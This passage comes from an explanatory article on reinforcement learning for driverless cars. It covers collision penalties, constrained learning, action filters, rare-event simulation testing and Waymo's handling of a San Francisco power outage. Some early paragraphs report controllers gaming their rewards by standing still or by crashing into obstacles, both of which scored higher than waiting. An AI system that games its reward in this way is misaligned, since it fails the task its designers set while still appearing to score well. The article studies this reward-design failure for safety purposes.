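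A large crash penalty L also makes small improvements harder to detect. The fast car crashes on 4 passages in 10,000, so the penalty per passage has a standard deviation of 0.02L. The algorithm needs about 1,600 passages to detect an improvement of half a second in ordinary driving if L is 1,000 seconds, and about 160,000 if L is 10,000 seconds.

In *Fine-grained acceleration control for autonomous intersection management using deep reinforcement learning*, Mirzaei and Givargis (2017) trained a single controller to command every vehicle on a small street grid. Large collision penalties made the controller too conservative and learning extremely slow, and collisions still occurred. The researchers replaced the penalty with an automatic stop for any vehicle that came too close to another. Stopping and restarting took time, so the controller learned to avoid close encounters to finish sooner.

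In an extreme case from Huang and colleagues' comparisons in CARLA, one controller received −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, so standing still earned the highest possible reward. It collided in 8% of training episodes and travelled an average of 14 metres per episode. Another controller, with a reward function written by a language model, collided in 93% of episodes and travelled an average of 1,284 metres. The nearly stationary car therefore had fewer collisions per episode but more per kilometre, at about 6 compared with 0.7. On the test routes, it averaged 0.45 km/h and never reached a destination.

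Too small a collision penalty can encourage crashes. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose route is blocked by a stationary obstacle. A human driver would wait, but a learned controller may drive into the obstacle if waiting is penalized more than crashing. For example, if each step of waiting loses 1 point and the discount factor γ is 0.99, waiting forever loses a discounted total of 100 points, so a collision penalty of 50 makes crashing immediately the higher-scoring choice. The paper's own reward function has no penalty for running out of time.

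A controller that can already drive before reinforcement learning begins is less likely to learn to stand still. Cao, Bıyık and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning based Control of Imitative Policies for Near-Accident Driving*, first trained a timid and an aggressive driving style from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning then only had to choose between the two, with a small penalty per step and an extremely large penalty for collisions. Each choice lasted several time steps, which makes the collision penalty easier to learn from. If an episode has 200 steps and each choice lasts 10, for instance, the penalty falls on one decision in 20 instead of one step in 200. The combined controller was safer and more efficient than either style alone.

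### Penalising danger before impact

A controller can also learn from dangerous moments that do not end in a crash. Abouelazm and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as the car gets too close to another vehicle. The desired clearance assumes that the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, while the learned car accelerates throughout its reaction time and then brakes gently:

clearance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

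Here v is the learned car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead and ρ is the reaction time, which the study sets at 0.3 seconds. The study sets the learned car's maximum acceleration a at 6 metres per second squared, its gentle braking b at 4 and the other vehicle's hardest braking B at 8. With these values, two cars travelling at 6 metres per second need a gap of 7.4 metres. Counting only the distance along the lane, the penalty is 0.06 at that gap, 0.78 at half of it and 1 at contact. The controller therefore receives a penalty on every close approach, long before it has crashed often enough to learn from crashes.

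The researchers trained controllers with and without this risk term and tested them at intersections that had not appeared in training. Density is the number of vehicles and obstacles as a share of the maximum. Each cell gives the result without the risk term, then with it.

| Traffic density | Collisions | Left the road | Mean speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% → 19.6% | 0.2% → 7.3% | 3.26 → 3.47 m/s |
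| 0.75 | 53.9% → 30.5% | 0.1% → 8.9% | 3.13 → 3.11 m/s |
| 1.0 | 62.7% → 38.8% | 0.0% → 12.8% | 2.91 → 2.78 m/s |

With the risk term, collisions fell by 38% to 45% with little change in speed. The 21% in the paper's abstract matches the average fall in percentage points. But the car left the road more often, possibly because it was swerving away from other vehicles, and this offset 38% to 54% of the gain. Counting only collisions would have made the risk term look about twice as useful as it was.

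Huang and colleagues went further and removed the collision penalty. Vision-language models, used only during training, score how safe each scene looks, and the desired speed is that score multiplied by the maximum speed. If the score falls to 0.2 as a pedestrian approaches the road, a car at maximum speed gets a fifth of the speed reward it would get by slowing to the desired speed.

Removing the penalty made little difference on the test routes. The controller reached its destination on 50% of routes without the penalty and 57% with it, averaged 0.20 collisions per route in both cases, and drove slightly faster without it. But crashing into another vehicle still ended a training episode, which lowers the return even without a penalty.

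Collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists had no such consequence, so they are a stricter test. The controller hit at least one of them in 27% of late training episodes, compared with 33% and 34% for two other controllers trained without a penalty. Over all of training, it had 476 such collisions, compared with 556 and 608 for the other two, but its total varied widely between the three training runs. The safety scores probably helped, but the controller was still unsafe around pedestrians.

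Fu and colleagues tested which of their 1-point penalties matter by adding them one at a time to a model that had already learned to drive by imitation.

| Penalised events | Routes completed | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 49.3% | 75.9 |
| Collisions | 50.7% | 75.4 |
| Collisions and red lights | 51.5% | 76.0 |
| The above and leaving the route | 51.9% | 77.0 |
| The above and stop signs | 55.1% | 78.0 |

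The collision penalty alone changed little, and success in emergency-braking scenarios stayed at 60%. The stop-sign penalty brought the largest gain, which the researchers attribute to its close link to one decision the model can make, to stop. A crash can follow from many earlier decisions, so the collision penalty gives less information about which one to change. With 220 test routes, the completion rate varies by about 3.4 percentage points by chance, so even the total gain of 5.8 points is uncertain.

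Training with these small penalties was also fragile. Fu and colleagues added a term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Without this term, reinforcement learning lowered the completion rate from its starting point to 46.7%. Training for too long with the term lowered the rate to 45.1%, apparently because the model overfitted to recent experience and forgot what it had learned earlier.

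### A limit on collisions instead of a price

With a fixed collision penalty, the controller will take any risk that saves enough time to outweigh the expected penalty. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, an engineer instead sets the highest acceptable collision probability and trains the controller to drive as fast as possible within that limit.

In the van example, the conditional collision probability is 0.4 for fast passing and 0.02 for slow passing. With a limit of 0.001 collisions per passage, the car may pass fast up to p = 0.001/0.4 = 0.0025 and slowly up to p = 0.001/0.02 = 0.05. Above p = 0.05, neither speed meets the limit. The table compares this limit with the earlier penalty of 1,000 seconds and gives the collision probability per passage.

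| Event probability | Best option with the penalty | Fastest option within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | fast, 0.0008 | fast, 0.0008 |
| 0.01 | fast, 0.0040 | slow, 0.0002 |
| 0.03 | slow, 0.0006 | slow, 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | slow, 0.0020 | none |

In the last row (p = 0.1), a controller trained with a fixed penalty keeps driving and has twice the acceptable number of collisions. With a limit on collisions, an engineer can see that the car needs another option, such as a lower speed, a different route or a better view past the van.

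Training algorithms usually enforce a limit through a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which is a safety penalty that adjusts itself. The controller minimises travel time plus λ times its collisions. After each batch of driving, the algorithm updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + β(Ĉ − d))

Here Ĉ is the measured collision rate, d is the limit and β sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty rises while the collision rate is above the limit and falls while it is below.

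Suppose p = 0.01, λ starts at 1,500 seconds and β is 100,000. At this event probability, fast passing is the better choice while λ is below 1,579. The fast car's collision rate of 0.004 is 0.003 above the limit, so λ rises by 300 to 1,800. The controller then switches to slow passing, which has a collision rate of 0.0002, and λ falls by 80 per update until it is below 1,579 and the controller returns to fast passing.

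Averaged over many updates, the car passes fast 21% of the time and has a collision rate of exactly 0.001. But if the engineer stops training at an arbitrary moment, the finished controller will either pass slowly every time or pass fast every time and collide at four times the permitted rate. Real controllers have more than two options and change more gradually, but they can oscillate in the same way.

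A multiplier that works at one event probability may fail at another. Suppose the engineer fixes λ at 1,600, which produces slow passing at p = 0.01, and uses it to train a new controller for a road where p = 0.005. Pedestrians step out half as often, so fast passing is now the better choice at this λ. The collision rate rises from 0.0002 to 0.002, twice the limit, even though the road has fewer hazards. At p = 0.06, slow passing has a collision rate of 0.0012, and no multiplier can bring it within the limit. λ will then keep rising for as long as the algorithm updates it.

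Some trade-offs avoid this problem. In the earlier version of the example, where the car could choose any passing time, the best collision rate was 2/L for all but the lowest event probabilities. A fixed penalty of L = 2,000 seconds would then meet the 0.001 limit at every p. Engineers cannot assume that a real controller has this kind of trade-off, so they need to check whether it still meets the limit at each new event probability.

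Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, applied a cost limit in realistic traffic. They trained controllers in 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recorded driving data and tested them in 75 others. Their cost combines the predicted probability of a collision with the harm it would do, so it can rise without a crash, but it was still close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes. They therefore used *prioritised replay*, which trains more often on the past steps that the controller predicted least accurately.

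Without a safety penalty, the average risk to other road users was 0.398 on the study's scale. Subtracting the penalty from the reward lowered it to 0.158. The full method lowered it to 0.099 with a limit of 1.0, 0.088 with a limit of 0.75, and 0.071 with a limit of 0.6. Without prioritised replay, the same tightening raised the risk from 0.134 to 0.139 and then 0.165. The results varied widely between scenarios, but they suggest that a stricter limit may not reduce risk if the controller rarely trains on the moments most relevant to safety.

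All the methods reached similar rewards in training, so the lower risk did not seem to reduce progress much, but Li and Okhrin did not measure throughput. In one scenario with oncoming traffic, their controller followed a cyclist to the end without overtaking, while the others tried to squeeze past. Waiting was safer, but on a busy road it would hold up every car behind.

### Blocking unsafe actions

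A limit on average collisions still lets the controller try dangerous actions, especially early in training. An *action filter* removes those actions from its choices. To decide which actions to permit, Bouton and colleagues calculated the highest probability of completing the turn without a collision after taking action a in state s. They set this probability to 1 for completed turns and 0 everywhere else, then repeatedly updated it:

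P(s, a) ← Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) × max P(s′, a′)

The sum covers every possible next state s′, and the maximum covers the actions available there. Collision states keep the value 0. The filter permits an action if its final value is above 0.9999. If none qualifies, the car takes the safest action.

As a made-up example, suppose a pedestrian is near the crossing. Going now succeeds with probability 0.999. If the car waits one step, the pedestrian has a 50% chance of leaving, after which going is perfectly safe. The value of going now stays at 0.999, so the filter blocks it. The value of waiting starts at 0, rises to 0.9995 once the calculation includes the safe exit, and approaches 1 as it allows for longer waits, so the filter permits waiting.

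The calculation grows quickly with the number of road users. Bouton and colleagues divided positions and speeds into a grid with 204 states for the learned car, 793 for the other car and 145 for the pedestrian. Covering every combination would take about 23 million states, so they solved the car and pedestrian problems separately and permitted only actions acceptable in both.

With a filter, even a controller that chose permitted actions at random had no collisions in 10,000 simulations, so the car was safe from the start of training. The reward no longer had to balance speed against crashes, so the engineer did not have to search for a penalty high enough to prevent collisions but low enough to keep the car moving.

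The guarantee is weaker than the threshold suggests, because each value holds only if the car drives as safely as possible after the current action. But the controller can take another small risk at the next step. If it accepted a risk of just under 0.0001 at each of 28 steps, the total risk would be nearly 0.003. The simulations gave no sign of such a build-up, but they used the same traffic model as the filter.

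The main objection to filters is their reliance on that shared model. Bouton and colleagues assumed that the learned car had access to each road user's intended route, and they warn that the model must be conservative for the result to hold on a real road. Such a filter also assumes an event probability, so it has the same weakness as a fixed penalty when hazards become more frequent. In the van example, a filter that assumes p = 0.002 and allows a collision probability of 0.001 would permit fast passing. If the true p is 0.02, the actual collision probability is 0.008, eight times the limit.

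A worst-case filter avoids this dependence by treating the hazard as always possible, but it reduces throughput all the time. With the clearance formula and settings above, two cars at 30 metres per second would need a gap of 79 metres, so a full lane would carry about 1,280 cars an hour, compared with 2,160 at a gap of 1.5 seconds. The filter still needs correct limits on what other drivers can do. In most episodes of Yan and colleagues' highway tests, a simple safety check failed to prevent a collision once other cars forced their way in.

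*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a compromise between worst-case rules, which require long gaps and intervene often, and prediction-based rules, which depend on assumptions about how others drive. Its safeguard simulates continuing the current driving policy and compares the result with braking or steering away. It takes over only if the alternative is clearly safer and the gap is already shorter than a worst-case rule would allow. In 90,000 simulations with aggressive traffic, it had fewer collisions than worst-case safeguards without intervening more often. It still has to estimate how each nearby driver behaves, so it could step in too late if a driver is unlike any in its model.

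## Estimating collision rates when failures are rare

A limit of one collision per 1,000 passages is useful only if an engineer can tell whether a controller meets it. The obvious method is plain, or *Monte Carlo*, simulation, which means running ordinary episodes and counting the crashes. This works well when hazards are common, but at the low end of a sweep, where they are rare, it can use up the whole testing budget without producing a crash.

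### How many episodes a test needs

If a controller collides with probability q in each episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no collision in n episodes is (1 − q)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when q is about 3/n, so n episodes without a collision give a 95% upper confidence bound on q of about 3/n. A controller that completes 1,000 episodes without a collision could therefore still have a collision rate of about 0.3%.

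Measuring the collision rate takes about 30 times as many episodes as bounding it. The relative standard error of the plain estimate is √((1 − q)/(nq)). Reducing it to 10% takes 100(1 − q)/q episodes, in which a tester would expect to see about 100 collisions. The table applies this to a hazard with c = 0.1, assuming at most one event per episode and no crashes from other causes.

| Event probability per episode | Collision rate | Episodes for a 10% relative standard error | Chance of no collision in 10,000 episodes |
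|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 9,900 | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 99,900 | 0.005% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | about 1 million | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | about 10 million | 90% |

In the last row, a test of 10,000 episodes would probably have no collisions, whether the controller hit one pedestrian in ten or one in a hundred. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) calculate that measuring a failure probability of one in a billion this precisely would take 100 billion episodes.

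Perfect records also make it impossible to choose between controllers. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared 50 versions of a controller that keeps a simulated humanoid standing, and 36 of them had never fallen by the end of plain testing. A more efficient test found failures in the weak versions, and the version chosen with it was more than three times as reliable as one chosen by plain testing.

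### Forcing the event

A tester needs far fewer episodes if the event happens in every one. With c = 0.1, a 10% relative standard error then takes only 0.9/(0.1 × 0.01) = 900 episodes. If 90 of them end in a collision, c is about 0.10 ± 0.01. At p = 0.001, the event therefore causes about 0.0001 ± 0.00001 collisions per episode, an estimate as precise as one from a million ordinary episodes. Because the rate of these collisions is proportional to p, the same 900 episodes also give the collision rate at every other event probability in a fixed-policy sweep.

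Multiplying by p is valid only if the controller's driving does not affect how often the event occurs. Suppose controller A leaves long gaps, so other cars cut in ahead of it once every 500 kilometres, and it hits 5% of those cars. Controller B leaves short gaps, so cars cut in once every 2,000 kilometres, and it hits 10% of them. A would appear twice as safe in a forced test, but it has one such collision every 10,000 kilometres, while B has one every 20,000.

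The controller's behaviour before the event must also not depend on p. The earlier controller, for example, drives slowly for 50 passages after a pedestrian steps out. In a test with a pedestrian at every van, it would drive slowly almost throughout, and the tester would measure c = 0.02. At p = 0.001, it drives fast on 95% of passages and its true c is about 0.38. To avoid this error, the tester can let the controller drive through ordinary traffic at the intended p before each forced event.

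Forced tests also miss crashes that happen without the event. If one in 10,000 uneventful episodes ended in a crash, the total collision rate in the example would double, but forced episodes would not reveal it. Ruling out a rate that high takes about 30,000 uneventful episodes without a crash.

### Weighting the results of a more dangerous simulation

*Importance sampling* makes the event more frequent in simulation without making it certain. The tester picks a simulated event probability p′, runs the episodes and weights each collision by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that episode's events on the real road divided by their probability in the simulation. The sum of the weights divided by the number of episodes estimates the real collision rate. The same ratios also correct training updates.

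Suppose p = 0.001 on the road and p′ = 0.5 in the simulation. In 1,800 episodes, about 900 contain the event and 90 of those end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 90 × 0.002/1,800 = 0.0001, as before. A collision in an episode without the event would have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and would add 0.0011 to the estimate, 11 times as much as the other 90 collisions together. That large weight is correct because episodes without the event make up nearly all real driving, but an estimate that depends so heavily on one collision is very uncertain.

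Unlike a forced test, importance sampling can handle events that depend on the controller's driving. At each step, the tester divides the probability that another driver would cut in on the real road, given the gap the car had left, by the probability used in the simulator. The weight of an episode is the product of these ratios, so long episodes have noisy weights, as they do in training. The method also requires a traffic model that gives the right probability in every situation.

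The ideal simulation would contain only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities. Every episode's weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single episode would give that rate exactly. Adaptive methods try to approximate this simulation, since building it exactly would require already knowing the failure rate.

A poor choice of sampling probabilities can hide failures while the estimate looks precise. Suppose pedestrians step out from the left and from the right with probability 0.0005 each, and the car hits 10% of them. The true collision rate is 0.0001. A tester raises the probability on the left to 0.5 but mistakenly lowers it on the right to 0.0001. In 1,000 episodes, the car hits about 50 pedestrians from the left and almost certainly none from the right. Each collision from the left has a weight of 0.0005/0.5 = 0.001, so the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true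 rate, with an apparent standard error of about 14%.

In about one test in 100, the car would collide with a pedestrian from the right. That collision would have a weight of 5 and push the estimate to about 50 times the true rate. In the other 99 tests, testers would report half the true rate with narrow error bars. The method is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repeated tests is correct, but that average would be wrong if the simulation never produced pedestrians from the right.

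Corso and colleagues estimated how often a simulated pendulum falls when a controller tries to hold it upright. They trained a second program, a sampler, to choose the disturbances at each step, using updates similar to those of reinforcement learning, and weighted the resulting falls to estimate the failure rate. With continuous disturbances, a single sampler tended to find only falls to the left or only falls to the right, and its estimates averaged 51% below the true rate of about 20 in a million. With two samplers, each specialised in one direction, the average error fell to 10%. Plain simulation, also with 50,000 episodes, had an average error of about 100%.

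One safeguard, *defensive sampling*, draws some episodes from ordinary conditions. If half the episodes are ordinary, no importance weight can exceed 2. Defensive sampling did not help in Corso and colleagues' experiments, possibly because ordinary disturbances almost never made the pendulum fall.

### Learning where the failures are

Finding a failure is easier than estimating how often failures occur, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to cover every kind that contributes much to the total. Uesato and colleagues measured how much effort each task took for a reinforcement-learning controller on simulated racetracks, where hitting a wall counted as a failure.

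| Task | Plain simulation | Guided by a failure predictor | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median controller) | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198 times |
| Estimate the failure rate within a factor of 3, with 95% confidence | 11,000 episodes | 750 episodes | 14 times |

The researchers trained the predictor on crashes from earlier, weaker versions of the controller because the finished controller crashed too rarely to provide examples. To estimate the collision rate, they generated random racetracks and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. A track with a 1% predicted failure probability was therefore ten times as likely to be kept as one with 0.01%, even though its predicted risk was 100 times as high. Using the square root keeps more of the less dangerous tracks than sampling in proportion to risk would, which prevents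 failures on those tracks from having very large weights in the estimate.

The predictor is useful only if the finished controller fails in ways related to how its predecessors failed. Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain simulation alongside the predictor and using the plain simulation's result if it produces several failures. This at most doubles the computation the test needs.

The *cross-entropy method* runs a batch of simulations of the system under test, keeps the most dangerous few percent, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied it to a two-kilometre stretch of highway with six cars. The method could vary the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds, as well as the driving style of the five surrounding cars. It produced 2 to 20 times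 as many dangerous events as plain simulation, with danger defined as a very short time to collision.

It was less clear whether the cross-entropy method reduced the total amount of simulation. For one controller, 100,000 episodes gave an estimate of 20 ± 9 dangerous events per million with the cross-entropy method and 20 ± 14 with plain simulation. But the cross-entropy method had used another 500,000 episodes to learn where to sample. If plain simulation had used all 600,000, its standard error would have been about 4.5 per million. The cross-entropy method did better with a second controller, which drove from camera images. After 20,000 episodes of learning, it gave an estimate of 59 ± 18 per million from another 50,000 episodes, while plain simulation gave 113 ± 46 from 50,000.

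*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a review, describes a different approach called subset simulation, which breaks a rare failure into steps that are each fairly common. For example, if one episode in ten brings two cars within 5 metres, one in ten of those brings them within 2 metres, and one in ten of those ends in contact, the collision rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. The tester estimates each factor separately, starting new simulations from the dangerous cases found in the previous step.

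*Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) replaced the sharp thresholds with a series of overlapping distributions that lead gradually from ordinary conditions to failures. It compared two controllers that had nearly the same average score in a car-racing game, 903 and 899. The first had a disastrous score about 25 times per million episodes and the second about 9.5 times. With the same simulation budget, the estimates of these rates varied by about 100% of the true rate under plain simulation, and by 48% and 35% for the two controllers under bridge sampling.

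On a simple mathematical test problem, Sinha and colleagues found that plain simulation outperformed the adaptive methods until the failure probability fell below about one in 1,000. On a harder problem with a failure rate of 16 per million, bridge sampling had a smaller error than plain simulation, but an older threshold-based method had a larger one.

In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) show why a method should not be judged by the number of crashes it produces. They simulated a car turning left across another's path, with a crash probability of 1.7 in a million. A version of the cross-entropy method produced more crashes than their own method but estimated a crash rate close to zero. They suspect that the cross-entropy method concentrated on only some of the possible crashes.

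Their own method's estimate settled after about 1,000 episodes, while plain simulation would need 1.76 million for a 95% chance of seeing even one crash. Over five runs, the estimates averaged about 2.8 in a million with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, which is the right order of magnitude but too variable to detect a doubling of the crash rate. The car under test also drove at constant speed and never reacted, which makes it simpler to test than a real controller.

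### Training the surrounding traffic

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) extended importance sampling to traffic with many vehicles. They trained the surrounding cars to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move at selected moments. Their method discarded 99.3% of the time steps in an initial experiment. With all the steps included, the cars never learned to cause crashes.

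The reward penalised crashes with large weights, meaning those that occurred less often in the simulation than on the real road, so the surrounding cars learned to make the estimate more precise. When these cars learned from traffic generated by their own current behaviour, they caused more crashes during training, but the final test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the training data with a fixed behaviour instead.

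On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, plain simulation needed 190 million tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. Simulation with the trained traffic needed 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer, not counting the traffic's training. The car crashed in 0.32% of these tests. Without the weights, that figure would overstate its crash rate in normal traffic, 1.58 per 10 million, by a factor of about 20,000.

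Several of the same researchers have since built this method into a wider safety assessment. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests. One checks basic skills in set scenarios, much like a driving test for people. The other uses importance sampling to estimate a crash rate in full traffic. Unlike a test that forces a dangerous event, the second test gives a car credit for avoiding danger, for example by staying out of other drivers' blind spots.

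*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) applies both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The system passed 6 of 14 skills. It had no collisions in 36 cut-in cases and none with pedestrians at crosswalks, but it collided in 79% of cases in which a pedestrian crossed elsewhere. The testers deliberately chose many difficult cases, so these percentages do not predict collision rates on real roads. Even for this mix of cases, 36 cut-ins without a collision only put an upper bound of 8% on the cut-in collision rate.

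In full traffic, the estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Plain simulation could have measured a rate this high, since observing 100 crashes would take only about 33,000 miles. For a system as safe as a human driver, it would take about 33 million miles, so the more efficient method would be much more useful. The traffic test also exposed a fault that made the car stop unexpectedly at some roundabouts, and the developers then fixed it.

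### Failures in commercial driving software

Most of these methods had been shown to work only on simple research controllers. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (July 2026), Warner, Eddy and colleagues, from Stanford University and the truck-automation company Torc Robotics, tried two of them on a commercial planner for driverless trucks. The planner chooses paths using a hierarchy of rules, then refines those paths by numerical optimisation. The test method used reinforcement learning, but the driving software did not.

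Every episode simulated a highway cut-in involving a car and the truck, and the simulator added errors to the truck's estimate of the car's position. The errors followed a bell curve that widened with distance. At 50 metres ahead, the standard deviation along the road was 2 metres. The researchers chose these errors as an upper limit on how inaccurate an acceptable sensor could be, and did not measure them on a real sensor.

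*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to choose the errors, with a higher reward for more probable errors and a penalty if the truck avoids a collision. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* generates whole sequences of errors, retrains on the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and repeats. Each method trained on 1,000 episodes before the test.

| Method | Test episodes | Episodes with a collision | Computing cost per collision |
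|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 2,000 | 0% | no collisions |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The 2,000 plain episodes put an upper bound of 0.15% on the commercial planner's collision rate under these sensor errors. The other two methods deliberately chose harmful errors, so their much higher figures are consistent with this bound. Failures are much harder to find in this planner than in a standard mathematical model of a human driver, which collided in 40.1% of plain episodes.

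Stress testing found collisions with little computation, but they tended to follow a single pattern. The diffusion method's collisions were more varied and resulted from more probable errors. Four of its nine collisions were physically unavoidable by the time the truck needed to brake, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner. The search also produced ten near misses.

To help engineers diagnose the collisions from stress testing, the researchers looked for patterns in 300 of the error sequences. They found three main groups, and a typical sequence from each group caused collisions again in every scenario they tried. Errors along the road mattered more than sideways errors. The first three patterns explained only about 40% of the variation in errors along the road, so they simplify what went wrong.

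None of these percentages is a collision rate for real trucks, because the researchers did not weight the collisions to recover their frequency. Even a weighted result would describe only trips with this kind of cut-in, so it would have to be multiplied by how often such cut-ins happen to give an overall rate. The study does show that these searches can find faults in a planner that can pass thousands of plain simulations.

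The number of failures a search finds also depends heavily on the search method. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, trained a car to make the vehicles behind it crash without crashing itself. On a multi-lane road, reinforcement learning found 155 failures per 1,000 samples and a cross-entropy search found 118. In a single-lane line of vehicles, reinforcement learning found 104 and the cross-entropy search found 528. The *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* review adds that counting many near-identical failures separately can bias an evaluation.

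### When the simulator is wrong

An engineer can check a simulated failure by recreating it on a test track. If the car handles the situation there, the simulator probably caused the failure, and some search time was wasted. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that a search can still find dangerous situations when its traffic model is inaccurate. But no search will find a failure caused by something the simulator leaves out, such as glare that hides a pedestrian from the camera.

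Track testing cannot confirm a collision rate as low as one in ten million, so errors in an estimate are harder to detect. If a tester assumes that the hazardous event has probability p = 0.001 and the true value is 0.002, the forced-event estimate will be half the true collision rate. Running 90,000 forced episodes instead of 900 would narrow the error bars but would not correct this error.

Small errors in a traffic model can have large effects on rare events. Suppose the model assumes that braking strength follows a bell curve, and a car crashes only when the vehicle ahead brakes at least four of the model's standard deviations harder than average. The model then predicts about 32 crashes per million braking events. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger, the true rate is about 139 per million, more than four times as high.

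Formal proofs also cover only the conditions they assume. Sinha and colleagues tested a controller for a simple simulated car that has to climb a hill. Other researchers had proved that the controller would succeed from every starting position in a given range if the car started at rest. When the car started with a tiny random speed, the controller failed about 16 times per million attempts.

Real crash data can reveal some of these errors. Liu and colleagues found 2.93 crashes per million miles among simulated human drivers, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. The mix of crash types was also similar. This is good evidence for the model of human traffic, but it does not test how people react to a driverless car that stops for no visible reason. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) uses crash data to guide the simulated vehicles,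 because existing dangerous scenarios can misrepresent how people behave, how vehicles move and how often situations occur.

An engineer who distrusts estimates of these frequencies can leave them out. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring the share of all possible scenarios that are dangerous, regardless of their probability. This measure cannot replace a collision rate. A controller that fails in 1% of possible cut-ins may crash more often than one that fails in 5%, if the first fails in gentle cut-ins that happen every day and the second fails only in extreme ones.

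## What driverless cars on public roads show

Testers can set how often a hazard occurs in a simulator, but on public roads its frequency can jump when a city loses power or a company sends its cars onto a new kind of road. Waymo's driverless taxis experienced both within about a year. These cases reflect the performance of the whole system, including the remote staff who help the cars. They cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Waymo has not disclosed how much it contributes to the taxis' driving.

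### Thousands of dark traffic lights in one day

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark on major roads. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions and did not cross. Others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo's cars were already programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Occasionally a car also requests confirmation before it crosses. On the day of the power failure, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the slow replies added to the congestion. Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains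 that the backlog also delayed the company's response to stalled cars. Waymo eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over and returned them to depots in groups.

Waymo's figure of 7,000 successful junction crossings is hard to interpret because the company did not publish the number of attempts. About 70 attempts failed if the success rate was 99%, and nearly 800 failed if it was 90%. Waymo also did not say whether it counted a crossing as successful if the car first blocked the junction for several minutes.

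Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and says they worked well in smaller outages. After the December failure, it began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. Requesting confirmation less often should shorten delays, but it may also lead to more mistakes. Waymo's post doesn't include a collision rate for dark junctions, so the effect on safety is unknown.

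### Why delays rise faster than requests

Driverless cars share remote staff, so how long a car waits depends on how many others need help at the same time. Suppose ten people answer requests that arrive at random, and each request takes one person a minute on average. Together they can handle ten requests per minute. The table uses the standard formula for such queues, with invented request rates.

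| Requests per minute | Share of staff time in use | Average wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.4 seconds |
| 8 | 80% | 12 seconds |
| 9 | 90% | 40 seconds |
| 9.5 | 95% | 99 seconds |
| 12 | 100% | keeps growing; 12 minutes after an hour |

From the first row to the fourth, the number of requests nearly doubles and the wait becomes more than 200 times as long. The wait is short at first because someone is almost always free. Near full capacity, a brief burst of requests creates a queue that takes a long time to clear, and above ten requests per minute the queue never clears.

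A blocked junction can make this worse. In a commentary on the outage, Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if they handle each car as a separate case. Requests take longer to resolve, and cars stuck behind the first one may need help too.

The straight-line rule from the theory section does not hold here, even though no car changes the way it drives. Each car might reach only one or two dark traffic signals, but its delay depends on how many other cars reach them at the same time. A simulation of a single car would miss this effect.

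An average event probability also does not show a surge in requests to staff. Spread over a year, 7,000 dark signals would be about 19 a day. If one crossing in ten led to a request, staff would receive about two a day instead of 700 in one day. The yearly total is the same, but only the surge could overwhelm them.

In the example, the queue keeps growing at 12 requests per minute. Reducing requests to 9 per minute would bring the average wait to 40 seconds. Adding three staff would bring it to 42 seconds without reducing requests, but those three people would have little to do on an ordinary day, which may be one reason to change the software instead.

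### Closed freeway lanes

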